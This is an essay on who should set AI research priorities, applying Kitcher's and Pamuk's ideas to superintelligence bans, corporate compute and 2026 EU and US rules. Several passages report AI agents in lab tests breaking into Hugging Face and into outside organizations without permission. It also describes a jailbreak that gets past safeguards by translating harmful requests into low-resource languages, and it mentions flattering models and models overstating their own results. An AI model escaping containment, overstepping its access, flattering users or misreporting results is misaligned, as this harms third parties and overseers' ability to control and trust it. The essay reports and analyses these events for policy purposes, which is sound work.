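In *What Kinds of Science Should Be Done?*, Kitcher has the deliberators decide which rights no method of inquiry may violate. They check each proposed right against what scientists know about those it would protect, such as adults, fetuses or animals. If they can't agree, they vote. An arbitrator then compares budgets only for projects that respect these rights.

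A right therefore works differently from a large negative weight in the expected-value formula, which a big enough benefit could outweigh. A project that violates a right stays excluded whatever its benefits. Kitcher's clearest cases are the experiments of the Nazi doctors and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. People still disagree about whether experiments may cause pain to animals or create clusters of human cells, and those who lose a vote on these questions may believe that their society permits a serious wrong.

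Some AI research would fail this test. For example, a company might measure how well a chatbot manipulates people by trying it on customers who don't know about the experiment. But the company could recruit volunteers instead, and much AI research has no human subjects. People who want to stop the most advanced research mostly object to what it would produce.

### Terrible results and escaped experiments

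Kitcher would also refuse research whose results would probably add to human suffering without any compensating gain, even if it violates nobody's rights. His example in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* is a study of how to cook broccoli, bananas and bluefish so that they explode with more force than the Hiroshima bomb.

This ground for ruling out research applies to a few narrow AI projects, such as training a model to make a virus deadlier in a way that doesn't help vaccine makers. A general-purpose model might also find cures, so this ground doesn't exclude it. The deliberators have to weigh its benefits against its harms, and they may well decide not to fund it. But that is a budget decision, which they would reverse if they thought the danger was lower.

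The rights of experimental subjects become relevant again if researchers cannot contain what they are studying. *Statement* (Aguirre 2026) recounts that AI agents in an OpenAI test run hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Nobody at Hugging Face had volunteered for the test. If a system can break out of its test environment, everyone it can reach becomes an unwilling subject. This lack of consent is a better reason to rule out some advanced AI research, because it applies even when the benefits are large. But it needs a threshold of risk, because a rule against imposing any risk without consent would also close most chemistry laboratories.

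### Kitcher on research that people will misread

In the 1970s, critics accused the biologist E. O. Wilson of lending support to reactionary politics by arguing that evolution had fixed much of human social behavior. Wilson replied that such attacks threatened free inquiry. In *Constraints on Free Inquiry*, a chapter of the same book, Kitcher argues that free inquiry sometimes ought to give way.

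Suppose researchers ask whether members of a disadvantaged group are naturally less suited to some profession. If people come to believe they are, old prejudices revive and politicians cut programs that help the group, but little changes if people come to believe they are not. The evidence will probably be indecisive, so a careful reader would put the chance that the claim is true at about 50%. But most people will treat the evidence as near proof, because it matches what they privately suspect.

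This bias can greatly increase the group's expected loss. In an invented example, the group loses 10 points if the public accepts the claim and gains 1 if the public rejects it. The research has a 90% chance of producing indecisive evidence, a 5% chance of proving the claim, and a 5% chance of refuting it. The group's expected loss is 0.45 points if people ignore indecisive evidence, but 9.45 points if they treat it as proof of the claim.

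Kitcher concludes that when all these conditions hold, researchers have a duty not to do the research. He thinks any duty to seek the truth is more controversial than the duty to protect people whose lives already go badly. One objection is that the same reasoning would have silenced Galileo and Darwin. Kitcher answers that they contradicted what almost everyone believed, so the bias ran against them. He argues that someone who claims to find racial differences in intelligence contradicts official opinion but agrees with what many people privately think. Kitcher would also give free inquiry the benefit of any doubt.

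He nevertheless opposes a legal ban, because people would conclude that officials were hiding an uncomfortable truth and supporters of the research would pose as Galileo's heirs. He expects much the same reaction if a government merely withdraws funding. He also doubts that appeals to conscience would achieve much, since researchers drawn to the subject will find reasons to reject his argument that they have a duty not to pursue it.

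Kitcher's argument applies almost unchanged to some AI research. A team that trained a model to detect criminals from photographs of faces would probably get ambiguous results. Police might trust them anyway, which would harm people they already stop too often.

Kitcher's argument carries over less well to catastrophic risks, because a model that can design a pandemic virus is dangerous however people interpret the paper about it. Biased reading matters more for evidence about safety. If a test can't show whether a model is safe, but a company eager to sell the model treats a pass as proof, the test may do harm by encouraging an early release. By Kitcher's reasoning, that counts against developing the test. But the test could also reveal a real danger, and his examples have no such benefit. It therefore seems better to have outsiders interpret the results than to give up testing.

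The case against a ban is also weaker for AI. Forbidding companies to build a system doesn't suggest that officials are hiding a fact about some group of people, though it might suggest that the government wants the system for itself. But Kitcher's doubts about conscience fully apply to researchers who expect fame or a fortune from their work. Legal limits therefore look more promising here than in the cases he had in mind.

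### Pamuk's case for a public veto

In *Politics and Expertise*, Pamuk argues that a democracy may ban a line of research before anyone has proved it harmful. Her argument concerns technologies that promise large benefits but could plausibly lead to catastrophe, and that would affect people who never chose to use them. Experts can't list all the possible outcomes of these technologies, let alone give each a probability. Her main examples are autonomous weapons and spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet, but the description also fits advanced AI.

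Pamuk starts from the widely accepted rules for experiments on people. At American institutions with federal funding, an ethics board must approve the experiment, and the participants must normally consent. The board ignores any harm that other people might later do with the findings. In a summary of her book for the London School of Economics, Pamuk calls this boundary morally arbitrary. If two harms are equally likely and equally bad, it is hard to see why only the one that happens in the laboratory should count. Researchers can't foresee every use of their work, but she holds them partly responsible for serious risks they could reasonably have foreseen.

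Pamuk proposes a collective decision in place of individual consent, which would let a single objector stop a technology that affects everyone. Experts could still block a project as too dangerous, and citizens could refuse one that experts had approved. A patient may turn down a drug trial out of fear, even if the fear is unreasonable. Pamuk argues that a democracy may also act on fear when the evidence is inconclusive, once experts have explained how far the evidence supports the fear. Citizens could also decide that the risk is worth taking.

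Zeynep Pamuk thinks decisions about dangerous research happen with too little public debate. In 2014 the US government paused research that makes viruses more lethal, and it lifted the pause three years later. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, she says it is very difficult to find any record of the reasoning.

Pamuk would give citizens more power than Kitcher would. Kitcher relies on experts for probabilities, so he has trouble when they have none to offer. Pamuk would let the public decide even then. The lawyer and bioethicist Alta Charo defends a position closer to Kitcher's in *Risky Science and Public Consent*, a podcast episode by Borel and Rothschild (2024) that includes artificial general intelligence among its examples. Charo recalls people asking whether a bite from a genetically engineered mosquito would turn them into mosquitoes. She would ask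 the public how much it values a benefit and how much risk it will tolerate, and then leave the decision to regulators with technical training.

Pamuk answers that releasing the mosquitoes among people who believed this would terrify them and destroy their trust in scientists. That is a good reason for officials to explain the release before carrying it out, but a weaker reason to let the same people decide, because the explanation may not convince them. Pamuk prefers public decisions made by a jury that has heard experts argue in a science court, and such a jury would be less likely to make the same mistake about the mosquitoes.

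In The Review of Politics, Matthew Cole (2023) objects that she treats the public as a single agent and overlooks its inequalities and conflicts of interest. In AI, for example, a healthy majority could veto research that people with a rare disease badly need. Cole also finds it odd that she argues for banning certain weapons without discussing the military's influence over research.

### Four objections to a ban

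AI research is hard to separate from its uses. To study a new ability, researchers often have to train a model that has it, and anyone who copies the model can use that ability. Pamuk finds a similar overlap in climate research, where a large enough field experiment is much the same as using the technology. This overlap complicates the argument, made by defenders of free inquiry, that knowledge itself does no harm and that governments should regulate only its uses.

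A related objection is that more research would lead to a better-informed decision later. Pamuk replies that by then a society may have invested too much to turn back, and that companies expecting large profits will have gained influence over regulators. AI companies have spent enormous sums on data centers, so both dangers seem real. But Pamuk accepts that these are hypotheses. *Risk and Fear* (2021) notes that arguments for stopping research usually assume that the research will lead to use, and that scientific uncertainty makes that assumption hard to prove or disprove.

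Rivalry between states is a more serious problem, because a country that stops alone may fall behind one that carries on in secret. Pamuk thinks a national limit can work when few people do the research. For example, by one estimate, fewer than a hundred people in the world were studying how to cool the planet with particles. She thinks only an international ban would work for autonomous weapons because they offer such a great advantage, and the same is surely true of advanced AI. Inspectors could look for the large data centers that the biggest training runs require, but inspections would become less effective as researchers learned to train capable models with less computing power.

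Safety researchers also need capable models to study. They can't observe how a model deceives its testers until some model can. If a ban covered only systems well beyond today's, they would have plenty of work for years, but they might never learn whether their methods work on stronger systems. The ban could exempt small, closely supervised experiments, but companies would then have an incentive to classify their products as experiments.

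### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its preamble, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories want to prohibit its development until there is both a broad consensus among scientists "that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

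Scientists thus judge safety, and the public judges whether to go ahead. The prohibition can be lifted only if both conditions hold, so either group can keep it in place alone. Pamuk also gives each group a veto, but she treats disagreement among scientists differently.

| Scientists | Public | Under the Statement | Under Pamuk's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree that it is safe | Accepts it | Prohibition ends | Research goes ahead |
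| Disagree | Accepts it | Prohibition stays | Research may go ahead |
| Agree that it is safe | Refuses it | Prohibition stays | Public may ban it |
| Disagree | Refuses it | Prohibition stays | Public may ban it |

The second row matters most, because AI experts are deeply divided about catastrophic risk. Under the Statement, a public that had heard both sides and wanted to proceed would have to wait until the scientists agreed. That rule makes sense if a mistake would be irreversible and waiting does little harm, but it makes less sense to someone with an untreatable disease. How much she loses by waiting depends on whether less powerful AI, which the prohibition would allow, could find a cure.

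The Statement does not specify how broad the consensus must be or who counts as a scientist. If 95% of experts had to agree, a small minority could keep the prohibition in place for decades. The word "safely" also involves an unstated value judgment about how much risk is acceptable. In Kitcher's division of labor, the public would set that limit, and scientists would estimate whether the project stayed below it. The Statement would fit his ideal better if the public set the limit first.

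The scientific condition requires a consensus that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, so scientists have to predict how companies and governments will behave as well as judge whether a safe method exists. A later text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, requires agreement only that it *can* be done safely. Scientists could agree on that while expecting a careless company to ignore the safe method.

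It is also unclear what would count as public buy-in. Mowshowitz reports that the organizers' own polling found 64% agreement with their position and 5% support for the status quo, but a poll taken today measures raw preferences. A better test would be to consult a citizens' panel after scientists had reached a consensus and the panel had learned what they concluded and why. The panel would also have to include people outside the country that builds the system, since they would share the danger.

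The condition for lifting the prohibition could also be circular. Scientists might not agree that superintelligence is safe until they have tested something close to it, which the prohibition might not allow. If nobody found another kind of evidence, such as a convincing theory of how these systems learn their goals, a temporary prohibition would become permanent. Some signatories might welcome a permanent prohibition, but the text does not call for one.

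### Supporters and opponents in 2026

The Statement gained more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The idea therefore has supporters in more than one political camp, but the signatures don't establish a scientific consensus or broad public support, since people who disagree don't sign.

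The coalition behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) is also unusually mixed, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* invites people to sign the declaration. Besides the conditional prohibition, the declaration contains limits with no provision for lifting them, such as a rule against designing AI systems that copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. Popular video creators are backing Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, which calls more simply for a global slowdown through international agreements.

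Governments took up the subject at the United Nations in September. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, reports that Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, which makes an effective worldwide ban unlikely for now. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke to the Security Council and called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Companies could accept all of these measures and still build more powerful systems.

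Some campaigners focus on a narrower target, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems. Aguirre wants governments to halt it and to require companies to get a license both before developing a system and before releasing it. In their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect urge countries to limit it. Restrictions on self-improvement may be easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence, because inspectors can examine how a company does its research, while nobody knows in advance which training run would produce a superintelligence. But AI already helps programmers with routine code, so governments would still have to decide how much of this help to allow.

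### When biologists stopped their own research

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape and infect people.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards better or could contain them. One kind would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. Several signatories worked in the field, so they were asking themselves as well as others to hold back. The letter had no legal force, but researchers largely complied.

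About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They largely ended the moratorium there, though Pamuk describes the meeting as the one where biologists imposed it. They allowed most experiments to resume, with precautions that depended on the estimated danger. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. A few experiments, including some with highly dangerous pathogens, remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976.

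A few lawyers and a group of journalists attended, but nobody represented laboratory technicians, people who lived near the laboratories or the wider public. The organizers limited the discussion to accidents, excluding biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. In Pamuk's terms, the scientists had considered harm but not consent.

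The technique has since produced insulin and many other medicines, and no known epidemic came from those early experiments. By Kitcher's standard, which concerns results, the scientists may have done well without the public. But they had advantages that AI researchers lack. The field was small, much of it depended on public money, and the pause lasted only about seven months. Biologists could also reduce the danger before they had measured it exactly, by using weaker bacteria. Nobody has an equally simple way to weaken a superintelligence and still learn whether the full-strength version would be safe.

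The public did get a say in one city, Cambridge, Massachusetts. When Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work in 1976, the city council suspended the riskier experiments and appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse and a nun. The board heard from scientists on both sides for months, and in January 1977 it recommended that the research go ahead with some extra precautions. The residents could have recommended a ban, but they reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar, though on experiments that most biologists already considered safe enough to do.

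## How company-run AI research departs from the ideal

The Cambridge city council could delay Harvard's experiments because Harvard wanted to do them in the city. No board of residents reviews an AI company's research plans, and the company pays for the research with its own money or its investors'. Kitcher's procedure fits this arrangement poorly because it has an arbitrator divide up a society's research budget, and nobody holds such a budget for AI. A few companies control most of the money and equipment, and each has its own plans.

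### Who pays, and who owns the chips

Stanford University's 2025 AI Index found that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, and that private investors put about $109 billion into American AI that year. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned more than $300 billion of capital spending for 2025, much of it on data centers. President Biden's budget request for 2025 included about $3.3 billion for nonmilitary AI research.

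These amounts measure different things, since investors' money also pays for sales staff, and data centers also serve customers. Spending on computing power for research and training is a narrower and more useful comparison. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on it in 2024, more than the request for all the civilian agencies of the US government.

Companies also own most of the computing power used for AI. In Epoch AI's catalog of AI supercomputers, their share of total computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The catalog covers at most a fifth of the world's capacity, so the exact share is uncertain. Universities still produce many of the most cited papers, often with public money, but companies decide which ideas to try at full scale.

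### How computing power becomes the agenda

In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to safety research. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team that was to use it, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received its share. OpenAI had hired the researchers and announced the goal, but whoever allocated the computing power decided how much safety research they could do.

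The assignment of chips matters even more when AI systems do the research. A human team needs salaries as well as computers, but AI agents that propose experiments, write code and interpret results run on the same chips as the experiments. Suppose a company uses 5,000 of its 100,000 chips to run agents that look for ways to make its model better at programming. It could give those agents new instructions and have them testing the model for deception within an afternoon. Moving 500 people from one subject to the other would take months of training, and some of them would resign.

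A shortage of trained people limits how fast a safety budget can grow today, but that shortage would then matter less. A government or company that decided to triple its safety research could do so almost as soon as it had the chips.

Scientists would also lose influence. Under external elitism, researchers set the agenda together with the people Kitcher calls "paymasters", who need them and so give them some power. An AI agent doesn't threaten to join a competitor if the company cancels its project, so the paymasters might set the agenda nearly alone, which is not one of the four arrangements Kitcher describes.

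People still have to pick the research problems and check the answers. Leading AI models can choose experiments efficiently when progress is easy to measure, but in Epoch AI's test they failed to match a recent human invention, and their reports overstated the results.

### Raw wants with money behind them

In *What Kinds of Science Should Be Done?*, Kitcher expects markets to choose research less well than either scientists or the public would. Scientists at least know why their own subjects matter, he reasons, and ordinary people know their own urgent needs. Entrepreneurs are further from both kinds of knowledge, and when they do respond to real needs, they respond to the raw needs of "those who pay". He concludes that a market in research will produce a "travesty" of well-ordered science. Elsewhere he gives the example that private funders support preventing hair loss before they support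 a tuberculosis vaccine.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, shows how closely a company can follow raw preferences. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later admitted to relying too much on short-term feedback. Users had rewarded flattery in individual answers, though few would have asked for a flattering model if they had thought about it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so companies can correct mistakes that their customers notice, but customers can't see which safety experiments were never run and so can't complain about them.

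Kitcher adds, in the chapter after *Organizing Inquiry*, that paymasters will probably prefer to manipulate what people want in whatever direction is most profitable. This would undermine his procedure at its starting point, because companies would have partly shaped the raw preferences that citizens bring to it.

In *Commercialization and the Limits of Well-Ordered Science* (2015), the philosopher Manuela Fernández Pinto argues that Kitcher's ideal is a limited guide to research as companies now practice it, because he took too little account of how the organization of science has changed in recent decades. Larroulet Philippi counts her among the critics who find the ideal too idealized to guide policy.

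Much about AI supports her view. Citizens cannot learn about projects that companies keep secret. Most of the experts who know about these projects work for the companies. Even an arbitrator who somehow found the best division of effort would have no authority over the chips used for the research.

Kitcher had answered a similar challenge thirteen years earlier, in his reply to Longino. She had asked how privately funded research could fit his ideal, and he found the question peculiar. He wrote that anyone who accepts the ideal should strenuously resist the privatization of research, and he counted it among the ideal's strengths that it makes the move to the market look like a disaster.

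He is right that a standard isn't wrong just because the world falls far short of it. If companies' research agendas differ greatly from what informed citizens would choose, that counts against the agendas. But the advice to "resist privatization" suits a government that still has most of the laboratories. A government that has 3 billion dollars when companies have hundreds of billions needs to know which small changes would help most, so Fernández Pinto's complaint seems fair on this point.

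### Whose money is it?

Some people would say that the companies' research agendas are none of the public's business. Keren defends this view by arguing that if everyone has equal rights, including property rights, then people may spend their own money and time on research even if a majority would choose differently in a real or imagined vote. He adds that a utilitarian could agree, since giving investors more say over research might encourage them to pay for research that benefits everyone.

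The argument is convincing for a retired engineer who spends her savings on a better chess program. It is much weaker for research that puts other people at risk, just as a landowner's right to dig a pond does not extend to undermining the house next door. Keren himself says that owners may choose only "within certain constraints".

Company law makes the risk to others worse by limiting what owners can lose to the value of their company. Suppose a company worth $500 billion is considering a project that would earn its owners $50 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The owners' expected loss is only $5 billion, so the project looks excellent to them. The expected damage to everyone is $1 trillion, most of which would fall on other people.

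Property rights can even count against a company. When agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, they interfered with someone else's property. AI companies also train their models on text and pictures made by millions of people, many of whom never gave permission. If those people have a claim on their work, the companies are using things they don't own.

Keren's argument still supports a limit on what the public may demand. The public may stop a company from endangering others, but that does not entitle it to order the company to study tuberculosis. Requiring safety research falls somewhere in between. An airline must maintain its planes even if its shareholders have no interest in maintenance, and a company that builds dangerous systems similarly has little basis for objecting to paying for the research that makes them safe. The owners' property rights don't settle how much research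 that takes, which is a question for experts and the public.

Property also gives taxpayers a strong claim over research that they fund.

### Languages that cost more

Kitcher names four ways in which a society's science is likely to depart from the ideal. One, which he calls the problem of inadequate representation, arises when the research agenda, or the use of the results, systematically neglects one group's interests in favor of others'. He warns that a group's absence from the decisions doesn't prove neglect, since someone else may look after its interests.

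Speakers of less common languages are a good test of whether company-run AI research meets the ideal. In 2020 Pratik Joshi and colleagues sorted 2,485 languages by how much data existed for training AI systems. They put 2,191 languages, with about 1.2 billion speakers, in the lowest class and seven in the highest.

Kitcher's Nonrepresentational Ratchet, by which early neglect makes later neglect look sensible, seems to operate here. Language models divide text into pieces called tokens, and companies usually charge by the token. In an example OpenAI published, its older system needed 27 tokens for a greeting in English and 145 for the same greeting in Gujarati, an Indian language. A Gujarati speaker who would have preferred her own language might choose English because it was cheaper and the answers were better. The company would then collect more English data and see little demand for Gujarati.

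But such gaps can narrow. With GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI introduced a tokenizer that needed 24 tokens for the English greeting and 33 for the Gujarati one, so the ratio of Gujarati to English tokens fell from more than five to less than one and a half. Gujarati has tens of millions of speakers, enough to interest a company. This is consistent with Kitcher's argument that markets fail groups that are small, thinly spread and expensive to start serving, which describes speakers of the smallest languages better than Gujarati speakers.

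The neglect extended to safety research, where it also affected people outside the group. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they got GPT-4 to help with 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. Developers had tested the safeguards mostly in languages with plenty of data, and anyone with a translation program could get around them.

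### Who failed to see the point of neural networks?

Scientists more often worry about the tyranny of the ignorant, in which society undervalues important questions because most people don't see why they matter.

The closest fit in the history of AI is a 1969 American law that barred the Defense Department from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. The department had been the main supporter of open-ended AI research, and in the following years its research agency moved towards projects with definite military uses. Even this case is doubtful, because Senator Mike Mansfield, who proposed the rule, wanted civilian agencies to pay for basic science, and an informed person could reasonably hold that view.

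The most harmful neglect in AI research was of neural networks, the basis of nearly all current systems, and the public had little to do with it. Networks were out of fashion for long periods after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique of an early version in 1969. Most AI researchers in the 1990s and early 2000s thought other methods more promising, though Hinton, Bengio and LeCun kept working on networks with help from a small Canadian program that began in 2004. Giving scientists more control would not have helped, because the people who undervalued networks were experts.

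Companies have also been more willing than Kitcher predicted to fund research on questions that people want answered for their own sake. Google DeepMind spent years on predicting the shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had worked on for half a century, and released its predictions for about 200 million proteins for free. Two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But a company can afford some research of this kind while its main business is growing, and proteins also matter to drug makers.

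### Promised translations and promised cures

Kitcher uses the term "false consciousness" for cases in which misleading promises win support for research that informed citizens would have supported anyway. His example is the Human Genome Project. Machine translation is an earlier case, and its full history is now documented.

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. It used a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and the organizers had chosen the sentences to suit it. One of the project's leaders predicted that machine translation might be a reality within three to five years. American agencies spent about $20 million on the field over the next decade. In 1966 a committee of experts reported that there was no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and most of the funding ended.

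The committee had recommended funding the use of computers to study language, as a long-term science. Informed citizens might have agreed to that from the start. But researchers had promised quick translations, so slow progress looked like failure.

AI companies' current promises are harder to classify. In January 2025 the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle joined President Trump to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centers. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, talked about cancer vaccines that AI would help design for individual patients in about 48 hours. But most of the computing power would go to general-purpose models, which companies use for everything from programming to advertising.

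AI companies publicly promise distant medical benefits, but their business plans show other motives, which looks like what happened with the genome project. But AI may yet deliver the cures, so it is too early to call the promise false. It is also unclear whether informed citizens would support the project, as Kitcher's definition requires. The promises don't seem to have won over the public, since most Americans think AI is developing too fast, yet the companies went ahead anyway. They need investors' money and officials' permission far more than majority support, so false consciousness explains less of their power than it did for publicly funded science.

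### An eye test in Thailand

Kitcher's remaining problem is parochial application, in which people defend a project by appealing to a principle that would also support other work that nobody does. Supporters of genetic research said it would spare children from terrible diseases. Kitcher points out that roughly a million American children were living in apartments with toxic levels of lead, which people already knew how to remove. Anyone who cared about children's health should have paid for that too. He suspects nobody did because most of the families belonged to ethnic minorities.

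Google's eye test for people with diabetes is a comparable case in AI. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Google had trained a system to detect the damage in photographs. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied how nurses used it at 11 clinics in Thailand. The system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to judge. Nurses often had to take the photographs in rooms that were not dark enough, and slow internet connections delayed the results. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist on another day, which for some meant a long journey.

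The aim of preventing blindness also supports buying curtains, better cameras and bus tickets, and training more eye specialists. Those might have done more for some clinics than a more accurate model. The case fits Kitcher's definition, but Google's own researchers went to the clinics, found the faults and published them. Supplying curtains is also a health ministry's job, so everyone who allocates health funding shares responsibility for the failure.

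A similar challenge applies to companies that justify capabilities research by saying it will save lives. The tuberculosis vaccine on Trefethen's list would also save lives. A company may have good reasons to leave vaccine work to others, such as having no expertise in it. But then it has reasons for choosing AI besides the number of lives saved, and citizens are entitled to ask what they are.

### What a government can do about it

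Governments have several ways to influence AI research, but most of them affect which products companies sell more than which questions they study.

| Lever | Does it reach the choice of research? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Yes, for those who take the money | Officials and scientific reviewers |
| Public computing | Yes, for projects that get time on the machines | Officials and scientific reviewers |
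| Conditions on market access | Rarely, though they may affect how safely companies do research | Officials, under laws that elected politicians passed |
| Disclosure | Only if someone acts on what companies disclose | Officials, who see most of the documents |
| Release controls | No | Officials, sometimes in secret |

Grants are the most direct way for a government to influence research, because an official who wants more work on a neglected safety question can pay for it. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. But companies may respond to such grants by spending less themselves. Suppose a company had planned to spend $50 million on interpretability, and a government then gives universities $20 million for the same subject. The company could use the universities' findings and move $20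 million of its own to capabilities research, leaving total safety spending unchanged. A government gets more for its money by funding research that companies would not have done at all.

Public computing lets researchers test ideas without asking a company. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 advanced chips. That same year, Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 in one Memphis data center. The American equivalent, a pilot program called the National AI Research Resource, relies partly on companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia to donate computing time and credits. A few thousand chips are enough for a good deal of safety research on models that anyone can download, but not for training a rival to the leading models. Outsiders can't examine the inside of those leading models unless the companies let them.

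Neither lever gives citizens a formal role, but adding one would be fairly easy. A citizen panel could decide what share of a public computer's hours goes to safety research, and scientists could choose the projects.

### The EU's powers and the research exemption

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

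Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports the first attempt to use the EU's AI rules against the leading companies. The Commission's AI Office wrote to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, and to Anthropic about a model that had gained access to three outside organizations without permission. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month.

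Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The agents escaped from tests, so the companies can argue that the exemption applies.

There are two replies to this in the text of the Act. The first is that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into another company's computers has certainly reached the real world. However, the companies meant to run the tests in isolation, and it would be odd if a containment failure turned a laboratory test into a real-world one. The second and better reply is that developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. That duty would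 mean little if the exemption covered everything that happens before release. It is less clear whether the duty extends to a model that a company never intends to sell.

If the exemption applies, a company could run very dangerous experiments for years, and the Commission could step in only when the company tried to sell the result. If it doesn't apply, the Commission can demand stronger containment and better monitoring during research. Even then, the Commission would be regulating how the company does its experiments, and could not tell it to do fewer experiments on capabilities and more on safety.

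The Act's disclosure rules have a similar gap. Developers must record how much computing power they used to train a model, and officials can ask to see the figure. But developers don't have to report how they divide their research computing between capabilities and safety, which citizens would need to know to judge the agenda. Developers could relabel capabilities work as safety in such a report, as they could under any quota for safety research, but it would at least give investors, journalists and voters figures to debate.

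### Release controls in the United States

The US arrangements of 2026 affect the release of AI models much more than research. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order directing national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model counts as powerful under the rules (Reddy, 2026, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the government can access such a model for up to 30 days before its release.

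Developers can formally refuse. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* cites a clause stating that nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models. The clause soon looked less important. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban on foreigners' use of one of them, Claude Fable 5, "chaotic". Later that month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a few government-vetted organizations. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

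Lawfare concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, and critics with different politics agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes an involuntary system of approval before release, while the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

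Government controls on releasing models can influence research indirectly. If a company expects officials to hold back models that are good at hacking, it has a reason to do useful safety research on how to remove that skill or keep it from the wrong users. But delaying a release to gain time could also speed up capabilities research. A company that isn't allowed to sell its best model can still use it internally, including for AI research, and may well use the chips that would have served customers to build the next model.

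Officials make all these decisions, with few rules to guide them. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the order relies on broad executive discretion, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions that leave companies unsure what the government wants. Some secrecy is sensible, because a published test of hacking skill could help attackers, but the administration reportedly declined to publish the framework itself after completing it in early August. Because voters know neither the test nor the rules, they can't judge whether officials stopped the right model.

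## Public exercises that have set research priorities

Kitcher left it to social scientists to find institutions that could approximate his ideal. Some research funders have asked the public what they should pay for, mostly in medicine. None of them copied his procedure, but they faced similar practical problems, such as whom to invite, what to teach them and who should judge which research is feasible. They also had to get someone to fund what the public chose, a problem that doesn't arise in an imagined discussion.

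### Patients who rank research questions

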